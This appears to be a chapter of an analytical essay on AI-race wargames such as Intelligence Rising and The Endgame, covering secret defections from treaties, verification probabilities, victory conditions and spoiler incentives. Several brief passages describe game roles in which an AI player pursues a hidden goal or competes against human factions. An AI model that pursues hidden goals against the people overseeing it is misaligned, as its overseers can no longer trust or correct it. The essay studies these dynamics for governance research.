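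Avin and colleagues had already seen something similar in the first structured games. In almost all of them, players pursued more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. But those games also showed that the rules do not make a race inevitable. Players found it easier to agree on safety if they started early or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology nearing completion. They sometimes excused earlier espionage or sabotage once such a threat appeared.

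### Blocs form along national lines

In the 43 games, the Chinese government and the Chinese company effectively acted as one team. Their players spent most turns planning together at the same table, although no one had told them to. American companies usually sided with their government too, but expected something in return, such as light regulation, and were more likely to deceive it. In most games, the two states competed indirectly by funding their companies, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, the states competed directly, which often meant they first had to take control of a company.

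With two American teams and two Chinese ones, national blocs are the obvious alliances. A game with a European government, or with three companies from one country, might produce different alliances. Avin and colleagues saw more variety in 2019, including stable alliances between governments and between the heads of rival laboratories. In that version, each player had a personal role, such as chief executive or head of the AI laboratory, which may have made it easier to form alliances with players on other teams. However, they had played only a small number of structured games, so the difference may be due to chance.

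The facilitators' rulings also treat the two countries differently. When the American government tries to nationalise a company, it must pass extra dice rolls that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. In China, nationalisation is easier, and the state and its company work closely together from the start. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that China therefore tends to coordinate its own side better on the way to safe RTAI. This result follows largely from the facilitators' prior judgement about Chinese politics. That judgement may be good, but the games are not independent evidence for it.

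The players' decision to sit together is more informative because no rule required it. It shows what the players, most of whom came from Europe or the United States, believed about China.

### Governments react late and stability falls

Government players tend to deal with problems that have already appeared. Some were still working on disinformation, data protection and autonomous weapons while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or getting close to RTAI. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other things.

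Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that, unless governments regulate or plan ahead, companies race ahead and create concerns that governments then have to address. It is therefore not a finding that companies outpace passive governments. The passivity came from the players, who could have acted early but in most games did not do so well enough to keep up, even though many of them knew a lot about AI.

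Governments in the game may act late partly because they are limited to two actions per turn. Real governments have many departments and can work on jobs, weapons and AI safety at the same time. A lack of ideas may also contribute, since players often struggled to invent effective regulation. Comparing games with and without the policy tree, which gives players a list of good policies, could help separate these explanations. If governments still acted late with the tree, a lack of ideas could not be the whole reason. The study covers only games without it.

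Global stability drops as governments fall behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example, meant as an illustration and not an average, in which it falls from 7 at the start to 2 or 3 by turn 4, at most eight years into the scenario. Stability falls because of hostile actions between the United States and China and because new AI applications raise concerns that nobody deals with. Players contribute to the fall by spending actions on national advantage instead of on these concerns. The speed of the fall also depends on how many points the facilitator takes away, so the figures cannot be read as a forecast.

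American elections add to the instability. Players often use their actions to help the president's party win, and a new president may abandon the previous one's agreements. The facilitators found changes from a Democratic to a Republican president particularly disruptive. In 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios for *Seeing the future of AI* that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

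China's players appeared more consistent and predictable than those playing the United States, and the rules explain much of the difference. The United States faces a scheduled election every two turns, while the study lists no equivalent rule for China. How disruptive an election is depends on how players portray the new president, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that even American players find it difficult to switch quickly from a president of one party to one of the other.

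### Losing blocs attack

In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from building RTAI. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation against Alphabet to halt its research or steal the results. Other attacks used conventional forces and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety.

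Fighting never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers' lives or work, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy RTAI in a hurry. In around a third of the more recent games, China used force to take over Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to get computing power. This had less effect than might be expected, usually slowing AI development without stopping it, but it increased mistrust.

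The attacks fit Katzke and Futerman's argument that a state would rather strike than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. But the game shares their premise, because its designers defined RTAI as a technology that transforms the world, and a team can win by building it safely. A player whose rival is about to win this way has little to lose by attacking. The game is also nearly over by then, so the team doesn't need to save its missiles, protect its reputation or live with the consequences of a war, as a real government would.

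Players still choose to attack, since they could also negotiate or accept defeat. The facilitators came to think that losing sides attack because they expect the winner to impose its values on them. They now regard an agreement that guarantees each state's autonomy after RTAI as critical to a good outcome. Running the same late-game crisis several times with such a guarantee and several times without it would test that idea directly. Letting play continue for a few turns after RTAI arrives would also show whether teams are as ready to attack when they have to play through the aftermath.

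## Secret actions and hidden information

A team has to find out who is leading an AI race before it can attack the leader. In Intelligence Rising, teams learn this from published research or by spying. Most race models fix in advance what each developer knows, but players in a role-play game can hide information, look for what others are hiding, and lie.

A game can hide what a team does, what it can do, and what it wants. A company might secretly train a model that it has promised not to train, or have a much more capable model in its laboratory than the one it sells. A government might sign a treaty that it intends to break. Inspecting data centres could expose a secret training run, and testing unreleased models could show how capable they are. But neither would show whether a government will still want to keep a treaty once it can win without one. In some games, a player who acts as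 the AI also has a hidden goal.

### Simultaneous moves and secret moves

In Intelligence Rising, teams choose their moves simultaneously, so each move stays hidden until the facilitator announces the results. The facilitator resolves secret actions privately, so the other teams start the next turn without knowing about them.

The difference matters because a developer can only respond to what it sees. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 5. Suppose two developers agree to hold back for four turns, and each will race from then on if it sees the other race. If moves become public after each turn, a developer that races from the first turn gets 5, 2, 2 and 2, or 11 in total, compared with 12 for keeping the agreement. If it can race in secret, it gets 5 every turn, or 20 in total.

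Secrecy gives a developer no added advantage in the last turn, because nobody has time to respond even to an open breach. A developer that holds back for three turns and races in the fourth gets 14. Designers can weaken this effect by not telling players which turn is the last, as Fernández Domingos and Han did by ending their laboratory race at random.

### Espionage and broken promises

A team in Intelligence Rising can hide a policy action or its allocation of AI talent, and many teams do. Governments often spend cyber power on stealing or sabotaging research, and companies do too. Some teams use older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees.

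Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of AI models, or of the methods behind them, was among the most common events in their games. It often surprised the victims near the end, when they realised that the whole game's work might have been wasted. Late in a game, one bloc often leads in AI research and the other in cyber power. The bloc with more cyber power can then steal the other's research, sometimes even when the leading companies and states have pooled their defences.

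Stealing research makes a team more capable as well as better informed. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities, a leader with a gap of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses full safety. If the runner-up steals enough research to cut the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

In most games, teams used underhand methods in private while criticising others for them in public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of Microsoft signing a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, then carrying on in secret. Yet players rarely prioritised audits of AI laboratories.

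Teams may also keep safety research to themselves, because publishing it could reveal how their AI works. They can reach the end of a game with very different levels of safety research and no clear idea of what the others have done. This uncertainty makes the final turns even less stable.

The facilitators noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because players can see military forces growing, whereas a team can often build up cyber power in private. But they also observe that players seemed to regard cyber attacks as a smaller breach of international norms than military ones, so teams may have used cyber power more readily, whether or not others could see it.

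### Treaties and the defection check

The parties agreed in only a few of the games to slow down RTAI development or carry it out jointly. To find out whether they keep such an agreement, the facilitator can use an optional rule called the defection check. Each party secretly tells the facilitator whether it is complying or trying to defect. The facilitator indicates how easy defection would be, which is easier when the parties have put less effort into verification.

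Usually at least one team with a lot of AI talent defected from the agreement. Deception could make the agreement collapse, with a sharp fall in global stability and a cyber or military conflict at the end of the game. Agreements that players rushed to draft in the final turns often led to defections. Players had the best prospects when they recognised the problem early, built trust over years and then signed a treaty with rigorous verification.

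Most players could have kept their promises and still produced these results. If each of four parties had an 80 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, at least one would defect in 59 per cent of games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many parties complied, and they do not compare treaties with strong and weak verification.

### An agreement that collapsed

The outcome of one online game, later recounted in print by the facilitator and three of the five players, depended heavily on which moves were secret and when the others became public. The American team led talks that took six years of game time and ended in an agreement with China, Tencent and Alphabet to stop most research into new AI capabilities and concentrate on safety. The agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no assurance of oversight. It also did not bind companies that no player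 controlled, and these kept advancing.

China had been spending heavily on secret cyber operations since the first turn. Its player had played before and planned to seem cooperative while secretly building up power. He expected the others, who cared about AI safety, to want a happy ending. China's dice rolls failed in the first two turns, but the investment still brought it lasting benefits. Its player also left a ban on hacking out of a later draft of the agreement, and an American player in a hurry signed it without noticing.

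When the American team realised how strong China had become, China was close to winning through cyber power. The Americans agreed to ignore it if Alphabet researched cyber weapons, which the agreement did not allow. Alphabet instead openly researched human-level decision-making, a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its player had wanted to keep this secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. By the time the problem was clear, Alphabet had already assigned its talent and could no longer hide the research.

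| Move | Who knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China builds up cyber power | Hidden from the American team | No response until China is close to winning |
| The United States lets Alphabet break the agreement | The American team and Alphabet | No response from China |
| Alphabet takes a step towards AGI | Everyone | China attacks Alphabet |

China attacked Alphabet's headquarters with conventional forces and its servers with cyber weapons. This left Alphabet with one unit of AI talent, and its attempt to build AGI failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. A coalition led by China still won through cyber power, and after years of safety checks it successfully deployed an RTAI system.

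China had exploited the agreement and Alphabet had broken it, but only Alphabet's move was public, so China could present its attack as a defence of the agreement while other countries blamed the United States. If Alphabet had worked in secret, China would have had to discover the research before it could respond. Alphabet would also have had to keep the secret for longer, because it still needed another step to reach AGI. If Alphabet had acted openly several turns earlier, China would have had less cyber power for an attack.

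The facilitator's rulings also affected the game. Alphabet's move caught him off guard, and he wrote afterwards that Alphabet could plausibly have hidden its work from the American government, but that he should have rolled dice to determine whether it succeeded.

### How much checking a promise needs

Suppose that a developer has promised to hold back and expects its rival to do the same. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, keeping the promise pays 3. Cheating pays 5 if the rival does not detect it and 2 if it does, because the rival then races too. If the probability of detection is *q*, cheating pays on average

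5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q*

Keeping the promise gives at least as high a payoff as breaking it when *q* is two thirds or more. The required probability depends on the payoffs and the inspectors' accuracy.

| Case | Probability of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 67% |
| Detected cheating pays 0 instead of 2 | 40% |
| Undetected cheating pays 10 instead of 5 | 88% |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 10% of the time | 70% |

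In the last case, a false accusation starts a race, so an honest developer sometimes gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The third case is closest to the fear behind most arguments for racing. The larger the payoff from a secret breakthrough, the closer the chance of detection has to be to 100%.

The longer a secret project runs, the more chances inspectors have to find it. If cheating takes three turns to succeed, a 31 per cent chance of detection in each turn is enough to give inspectors a two-thirds chance of catching it overall. If cheating can succeed in one turn, they have only one chance to detect it.

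In a stag hunt, a developer that trusts its rival to cooperate would keep its own promise even if nobody checked, so inspections would matter only for building that trust.

In the defection check, the facilitator in effect sets *q*. If a treaty has so little verification that *q* is one third, cheating yields 4 and complying yields 3. Frequent defections may therefore show that players wrote weak treaties, not that they would break strong ones.

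### When it helps to know a rival's capability

Inspections may also reveal how capable each side is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, without an agreement, rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions to get ahead when they learn they are close.

The balance depends on decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead wins. In the model, a state whose score is *k* higher than its rival's wins with probability

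1/(1 + e^(−*mk*))

where *m* is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 2, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20. If two states are level, one of them can gain such a lead by cutting its safety by 0.1. This is tempting when *m* is 20, but when *m* is 2 it adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of winning.

Close rivals that know each other's capabilities therefore become much more careful as decisiveness falls. When capabilities are private, caution grows more slowly, because a weak state that does not know its rival's strength may still take risks to catch up. This explains why public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge in the simulation only when *m* was above 6.

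Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases:

| Capabilities | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Public | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with America's 40. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this build-up.

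The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they rushed to launch a satellite of their own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme hidden and built six bombs without setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil know how far they are behind the nuclear powers and have chosen not to race.

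These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, since other causes could explain each one. The missile case also fits the model poorly. Emery-Xu and colleagues set out to explain races for new technologies, in which states cut precautions to finish first, but most of the American build-up produced more of an existing weapon.

Their model also takes what developers know as given, whereas real developers can choose what to reveal and can spy on each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that espionage probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons a firm might publish a success, such as to show its strength or to persuade cautious rivals to leave the race.

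When some developers can prove their strength, others may reveal their weakness by staying silent. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI on the defender's side knows whether the defender is weak and can tell the attacker. Because the AI would speak up whenever that helped the defender, the attacker can treat its silence as a sign of weakness. The defender does worse on average than it would without the AI. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to reveal nothing useful, but would have a reason to break that commitment once it knew the facts. A voluntary scheme for publishing test results could put weaker AI developers in a similar position.

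### Stopping when the rival may not notice

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and study how much the difficulty of enforcement depends on what firms can see.

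In their model, two firms improve their technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Further progress may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, each firm would want to stop if its rival did, so each knows that if it stops, the other will follow.

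This reasoning can fail if news of a stop arrives late. The firm that stops first then loses ground while its rival keeps working, and the danger continues. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 30 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 5 per cent, and future profits are discounted at 10 per cent. The race carries a 27 per cent chance of disaster each year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these values, in multiples of the firm's current annual profit:

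| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Race forever | 5.9 |
| Stop first; the rival notices after a month on average | 9.7 |
| Stop first; the rival notices after a year on average | 7.5 |
| Stop first; the rival notices after five years on average | 4.5 |

With these figures, stopping first is worthwhile only if the average delay is less than about 28 months. If it is longer, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

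Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure what its rival wants, since the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms can stop at once in one equilibrium and race to disaster in another.

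At this intermediate level of trust, a modest increase in the speed of detection can make matters worse, even if a large one would help. Each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each may prefer to stop second, which can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once. If detection becomes faster still, a firm loses so little by stopping first that this equilibrium returns.

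In a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down and speed up again, but rivals see new capabilities only when a firm deploys them. Suppose both firms agree to work at half speed, and deployment comes six months after development. A firm that secretly works at full speed gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival sees any sign of it. A longer delay makes this more tempting. In the model, undeployed capabilities carry no risk. If they were dangerous inside the laboratory, the secret work would also expose both firms to a danger that only one knew about.

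These results are compatible with those of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who model states that choose once and cannot respond to each other. Inspectors could help firms respond to each other without revealing how close they are, by reporting only whether each firm has kept to an agreed limit.

### What secrecy rules can test

Secret actions let a facilitator see which promises players break when they think nobody is watching. In Intelligence Rising, the teams that secretly broke promises to hold back AI research were those with a lot of AI talent. Anyone enforcing a treaty would have to watch such teams most closely, although their defection is partly a result of the game's rules, since a team with little talent gains little by breaking a limit on research. Players used secret actions freely but seldom made it a priority to audit others.

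The games cannot show how often inspectors would catch a real breach, because the facilitator decides how easy it is to cheat. Hiding an action may also be easier in a game than in reality. A player only has to declare an action secret, whereas a large training run needs staff, chips and electricity, any of which could give it away. On the other hand, a real company has months to plan a deception that a player has to invent within a half-hour turn.

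The option to act in secret may itself encourage deceit, because players who see it every turn may assume that good players use it. The defection check goes further by raising the possibility of cheating with players who might never have considered it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect deception in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is another's loss, and they describe their own game as implicitly zero-sum. But the option cannot fully explain the deceit, because American companies hid actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did, although both had the same option.

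Removing secret actions would create the opposite problem, because no one could break a treaty unnoticed and agreements would look easier to keep than they are. A better test would give several groups the same treaty under different rules. Some groups would face the defection check, while others could cheat only if they thought of it themselves and spent a policy action on it. If defections were common only in the groups that faced the check, the check itself would be causing much of the cheating.

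## Individual victory, shared victory and collective loss

What players hide, steal and attack depends partly on the game's victory conditions, the stated results that count as success for one team or for several together. In the online game of Intelligence Rising in which the agreement collapsed, China's player first considered building up AI, but switched to secret cyber operations as the game began. He later explained that a team wins if it stays 3 points ahead of every other team in one kind of power for a full turn, and that China started with 5 points of cyber power to the United States' 4. He was therefore playing partly to meet a victory condition, so his moves may not reflect only his judgement about Chinese strategy.

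Designers can end a game in four ways. Suppose an American company is the first to build RTAI and does so safely. The American and Chinese governments have both stayed independent and avoided a war, but the Chinese company is bankrupt.

| Ending | Rule in this example | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | The first team to build safe RTAI wins | The American company |
| Separate goals | Governments must stay independent and avoid war; companies must stay solvent | Both governments and the American company |
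| Shared victory | Everyone wins if the first RTAI is safe | All four teams |
| No victory condition | None | Nobody |

The victory rule matters most near the end of the game. If only one team can win, the Chinese government has a reason to attack the American company before it finishes its AI system. Under the separate goals in the table, a war would prevent the Chinese government from winning. If victory is shared, an attack makes sense only if the government thinks the company's system is unsafe. Without a victory condition, the decision depends on what the player believes a Chinese government would want.

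A six-round race simulation by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, gives teams separate goals. Each team has four private measures of success, scored from 0 to 100. The essay *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive* calls a game "cohabitive" if players care only about how many points they earn themselves. Such players will not give up points to make a rival lose more or to help a rival.

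Separate goals can still conflict. In the board game SSO, which its designer describes in Man O' Kent Games' *The Philosophy of game design* (2020), players have to work together and can all win equally. But each wins or loses individually, and sometimes one player can win only if another loses. A fully shared victory removes such conflicts and, with them, most of the need to bargain.

### Losing together

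Designers can combine any of these endings with a collective loss condition, an outcome that makes every team lose. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* lists two for Intelligence Rising. Everyone loses if global stability falls to 0 or if a team develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. A team can win by safely developing such a technology or by getting far enough ahead in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget. The slides list no shared victory.

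Board-game designers call a game semi-cooperative if players compete for individual victory but can all lose together. Game Sushi's *Semi Cooperative Games*, an entry in an online guide to game design, requires that collective loss be possible. Under this definition, a game is competitive if players help each other for a while but one of them always wins. In Republic of Rome, one of the entry's examples, players lead rival factions in the Roman senate, and all lose if Rome falls.

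Some writers use the term differently. Invincible Ink's *Term* (2018) applies it to cooperative games in which one player may secretly be working against the rest, as in Battlestar Galactica. Suspicion is a large part of play in these games because players must hide their intentions or work out those of others. A traitor wants the group to fail, whereas a company in an AI race may want everyone to survive and still take risks to finish first.

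### What a disaster rule does to the prisoner's dilemma

A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows when a collective loss condition gives selfish players a reason to be careful. As before, a developer gets 5 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 for holding back alone. Now each decision to race also has a probability *d* of causing a disaster, independently of what the other developer does.

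In one version of the rule, a disaster reduces only the payoff of the developer that caused it to 0. In the other, a disaster caused by either developer reduces both payoffs to 0. One developer's expected payoffs are:

| Outcome | Disaster hits only its cause | Disaster hits everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 5(1 − *d*) | 5(1 − *d*) |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 − *d* |
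| Both race | 2(1 − *d*) | 2(1 − *d*)² |

If the rival holds back, the two versions are identical. Racing is better when 5(1 − *d*) > 3, which means *d* < 0.4.

If the rival races and the disaster is private, racing is better when 2(1 − *d*) is greater than 1, so *d* has to be below 0.5. If the disaster is shared, racing is better when

2(1 − *d*)² > 1 − *d*

Dividing both sides by 1 − *d* gives the same condition as before. The rival's race may wipe out the developer's payoff whichever choice the developer makes, so it reduces the value of both choices in the same proportion.

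Both versions therefore have the same thresholds. When *d* is below 0.4, racing is always best. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best by matching its rival. Above 0.5, holding back is always best. Each developer that races here adds a danger of its own, whereas in RAND's model a second country that accelerates adds none, so no disaster in that model is bad enough to rule out a race.

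Sharing the loss does increase the damage. When *d* is 0.2, two racing developers expect 1.6 each if disasters are private and 1.28 each if they are shared. Sharing therefore increases what both would gain from an agreement to hold back, but it doesn't give either developer more reason to hold back alone. A developer with a cautious rival still gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, and the extra harm falls on the rival.

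The amount of trust needed in the stag hunt depends on whether disasters are private or shared. When *d* is 0.45 and disasters are private, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 29 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 18 per cent when disasters are shared. A developer then has less to lose by holding back alone, because a racing rival may destroy both payoffs anyway.

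Making a disaster worse changes the game much more than making it shared. If the payoff for a disaster is −5 instead of 0, racing is always best only when *d* is below 14 per cent, and holding back is always best when it is above 20 per cent. Between those figures the game becomes chicken, in which one developer races and the other holds back. The thresholds are again the same in both versions. A designer who writes "everyone loses" must therefore also decide how bad losing is compared with the other results.

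### The spoiler problem

In most games, a player either wins or loses. If losing to a rival counts the same as everyone losing, a player who is behind has no reason to prevent a disaster and may even become a spoiler by causing one deliberately.

Suppose that a trailing team has a 5 per cent chance of winning if it plays carefully, and that otherwise a rival wins safely. It could instead rush out an untested system. This would give it a 10 per cent chance of winning, but an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, a rival wins safely. If a win counts as 1 and every kind of loss as 0, the gamble is worth 0.10 and careful play only 0.05. If the team values a rival's safe win at *v*, it should play carefully when

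0.05 + 0.95*v* > 0.10 + 0.10*v*

This is true when *v* is above about 0.06. Even slight concern for the world after a defeat would stop this gamble, but a strict win-or-lose rule allows no such concern. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such a rule corresponds to an enmity of 1.

According to Game Sushi, a group enjoys a semi-cooperative game only if its members agree on whether losing to another player is better than losing together. Players who see no difference may sabotage the group while trying to win, which infuriates those who do see one. Many groups avoid the problem by ignoring individual victory. Hardly anyone who plays Arkham Horror, for example, cares about its individual winner. Other groups compete so fiercely that they almost forget the common danger. The entry adds that each group tends to have a narrow idea of the right way to play, and is unlikely to play the same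 game cooperatively one night and competitively the next.

Groups may play the same semi-cooperative game differently, which is a problem for anyone using such games to study AI races. Safety researchers might focus on avoiding the collective loss, while business students might focus on who wins. An observer who watches only one group could mistake its habits for an effect of the rules. Player Elimination's *the ethics of semi cooperation* (2018) calls the idea of semi-cooperative games "inherently flawed". Designers use victory conditions to steer players' behaviour, and a semi-cooperative game steers players towards competing and cooperating at the same time.

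### Remedies and what they cost

Designers can deal with spoilers by stating explicitly that winning ranks first, losing to a rival second and losing together last. A trailing player who accepts this ranking has a reason to avoid a collective loss. But the ranking also allows reckless players to blackmail the others. If everyone else would rather lose to a rival than see a disaster, a player who seems willing to cause one can demand concessions, as in the game of chicken.

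In Twilight Struggle, a two-player board game about the Cold War, a player who causes a nuclear war loses and the opponent wins. The essay *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* (2023) points out that this is unrealistic because everyone loses in a real nuclear war. But if a nuclear war made both players lose, nobody could beat a spiteful opponent, since starting one in the game is easy. Counting the war as a tie would not help either, because a player about to lose would prefer a tie.

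The rule also lets players shift the blame. When one player uses the Olympic Games card, the other can sometimes force a nuclear war by boycotting the Olympics. An AI game with a similar rule would need a way to assign blame for a disaster when, for example, one company releases an unsafe model after a rival has stolen its safety research. Players might then try harder to avoid blame than to avoid the disaster.

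League of Gamemakers' *Semi-cooperative Games* favours rules that stop one player from making the others lose. It suggests leaving out endings in which everybody dies, encouraging trade, or letting players save what they have won. In one dungeon game it describes, players could leave the board, store their treasure with their families and go back for more. A player who later died could still win with the stored treasure.

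In an AI race, this would be like letting a company keep its past profits after a disaster. That may be realistic for a scandal or a failed product, but not for a catastrophe that ends the economy. It could also make the leading company less careful, because that company would have the most saved profit to fall back on.

Designers can also remove the collective loss while keeping a common threat. In Kingsburg, all the players face an enemy at the end of each year, and in Survive: Escape from Atlantis they can share lifeboats, but neither game has an ending where everyone loses. Game Sushi notes that players are then less likely to be confused about their goal. But a game about catastrophic AI needs a collective loss to represent the catastrophe.

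Cohabitive scoring gives a trailing player a reason to keep earning points, even when they can no longer win. It works well if governments and companies mainly want security or wealth for themselves. But a government that fears a rival's military power also cares about who is ahead. If the game gives no points for being ahead, its designer has decided in advance that this fear doesn't matter.

### Why no team waited

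Intelligence Rising tests these incentives when a team is ready to deploy RTAI. In almost all games, facilitators offered the team a chance to delay deployment, yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues never saw a team delay over imminent safety concerns. The teams knew that an unsafe system would mean defeat for everyone, and they could not be sure of success because safety depended on earlier research and on dice.

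A calculation shows why a competitive team might take the risk. Suppose that its system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, and that another turn of safety work would raise this to 90 per cent. If *r* is the probability that a rival deploys first during that turn, the team's chance of winning by waiting is 0.9(1 − *r*). Waiting therefore improves its chance of winning only when *r* is below about 22 per cent.

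| Chance that a rival deploys first | Chance of winning by deploying now | Chance of winning by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 81% |
| 22% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 70% | 54% |

A team might still wait if it cared about a safe outcome under a rival. If *r* is 40 per cent and the rival's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, waiting is better for a team that values a rival's safe win at more than 57 per cent of its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their game implicitly zero-sum, which suggests that few teams think this way near the end. Teams may also be less willing to wait as the session nears its end, because they might not get another turn.

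The games that went well usually involved coordination or a pause, which is compatible with the finding about deployment. A team that waits alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, but a pause that covers all the leading teams reduces *r*. Teams can also agree to pause before any of them has a system ready and is close to winning. However, the pauses may not have caused the good results. Players who agreed to pause may have cared more about safety from the start, and their research might have made the final system safer even without an agreement.

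Players usually hurried, but in the online game with the failed agreement, China's coalition spent years on safety checks. It had time for them because it had already won through cyber power. The American state was close to collapse, so the coalition had no rival left to race.

An American player in the same game said the rules had influenced him. He realised too late that he would rather another team won than everyone lost. After the agreement collapsed, the American team tried to submit to Chinese rule to prevent a disaster, but failed because of the dice. The team then defended Alphabet while it tried to build artificial general intelligence, which he later compared to playing Russian roulette with the world. He had felt pressure to help Alphabet because that seemed better than letting China win.

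He also wrote that a strong enough wish for the world to survive would have made him indifferent to who won. He did not act on this because he thought doing so would spoil a fun, competitive game. He wanted a version in which all the teams could win together. Such a version would help show whether teams refuse to wait because they distrust each other or because the game gives them no reason to want a rival's project to succeed.

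The victory conditions cannot be the only cause of racing, because players raced in the structured games of 2019, before the designers had written down how to win. But the deployment finding comes from games that reward a team for finishing. Real companies have sometimes postponed releases, and they continue to exist when a rival finishes first.

### A game designer's doubts about The Endgame

The Endgame, created by D. Scott Phoenix, is a megagame in which about 40 players act out the future of AI over three rounds. A test group played it in Berkeley in 2026, shortly before Phoenix was due to present it to AI executives at a conference. Teams of three represent governments, investors ("Capital"), the public, the AI itself and companies such as OpenAI. An earlier version included the European Union, but its players had little to do.

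*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* is a game designer's account of attending the test. The players pursued goals that suited their roles. The xAI team, for example, wanted to place AI "czars" in government. Teams could attempt almost anything, and the game master decided what happened. The OpenAI team could announce a new model, and the China team could announce a cyber attack, without spending any money, chips or staff. The United States and China went to war early in the game.

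The designer considers how to write victory conditions for a second version. A conventional target, such as controlling a given share of the world's data centres, would defeat the purpose of a game in which superintelligence may threaten everyone. One alternative is to give each faction its own public list of conditions, with all the others losing if the AI meets its conditions. Players would then want to contain the AI and sabotage human rivals. The other is to have no victory conditions and play until time is up.

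The second option seems more "scientific" to the designer, but also less satisfying. The designer wants the game to produce data, educate the public and be fun to play, but admits that these aims may conflict. The designer concludes that players need some way to win.

Players still want something when a game has no victory conditions, so leaving them out does not make the game neutral. The team playing the public spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then tried to overthrow the American government. They may have believed that real citizens would revolt, or they may have been bored after two rounds with nothing to do. The test ended with the coup unresolved, and which explanation is right is not clear from the players' moves alone.

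Written goals make moves easier to interpret, but they also give players their motives. If the rules reward China for having the most powerful AI, a Chinese team that races shows only that its players understand the rules. A team that gives up its chance of winning to prevent a disaster must have had another reason. This is stronger evidence that the players cared about the danger, though they may have acted on their own values and not those of the government they were playing. When each team has its own goals, observers can see whether those goals are compatible and whether the players find a deal that satisfies everyone. Observers still need evidence from outside the game that real governments have those goals.

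When all the teams win or lose together, their cooperation is weak evidence that rivals would cooperate. Failure is more informative because it must come from something other than conflicting goals, such as poor communication or different views of the danger.

Limited resources would help observers of any of these games see what players prioritize. In The Endgame, a company that can train a new model and fund safety work in the same turn, without using up resources, never has to show which it values more. The designer proposes limiting actions with five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. A team that used its last computing power on safety tests would reveal more about its priorities than one that only announced them.

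Even then, observers need to know whom a player was acting for. The American player in the online game admitted that he kept switching between acting as he thought a Kamala Harris administration would and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government. Only he could have told the facilitator which role he was playing in a given move, and he worked some of this out only afterwards.

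## How games represent the AI itself

Players who act as presidents or chief executives can draw on what they know about real ones, but nobody has yet dealt with an AI far more capable than people. A game about building one must therefore rely on guesses about how it would behave. Designers usually make the AI a technology whose safety depends on dice, an event in a script, or a player with its own goals. Their choice affects what can go wrong in the game. Designers can use dice to penalize teams that neglect safety research, but an AI represented only by dice cannot secretly offer one team a deal.

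### Safety as a dice roll

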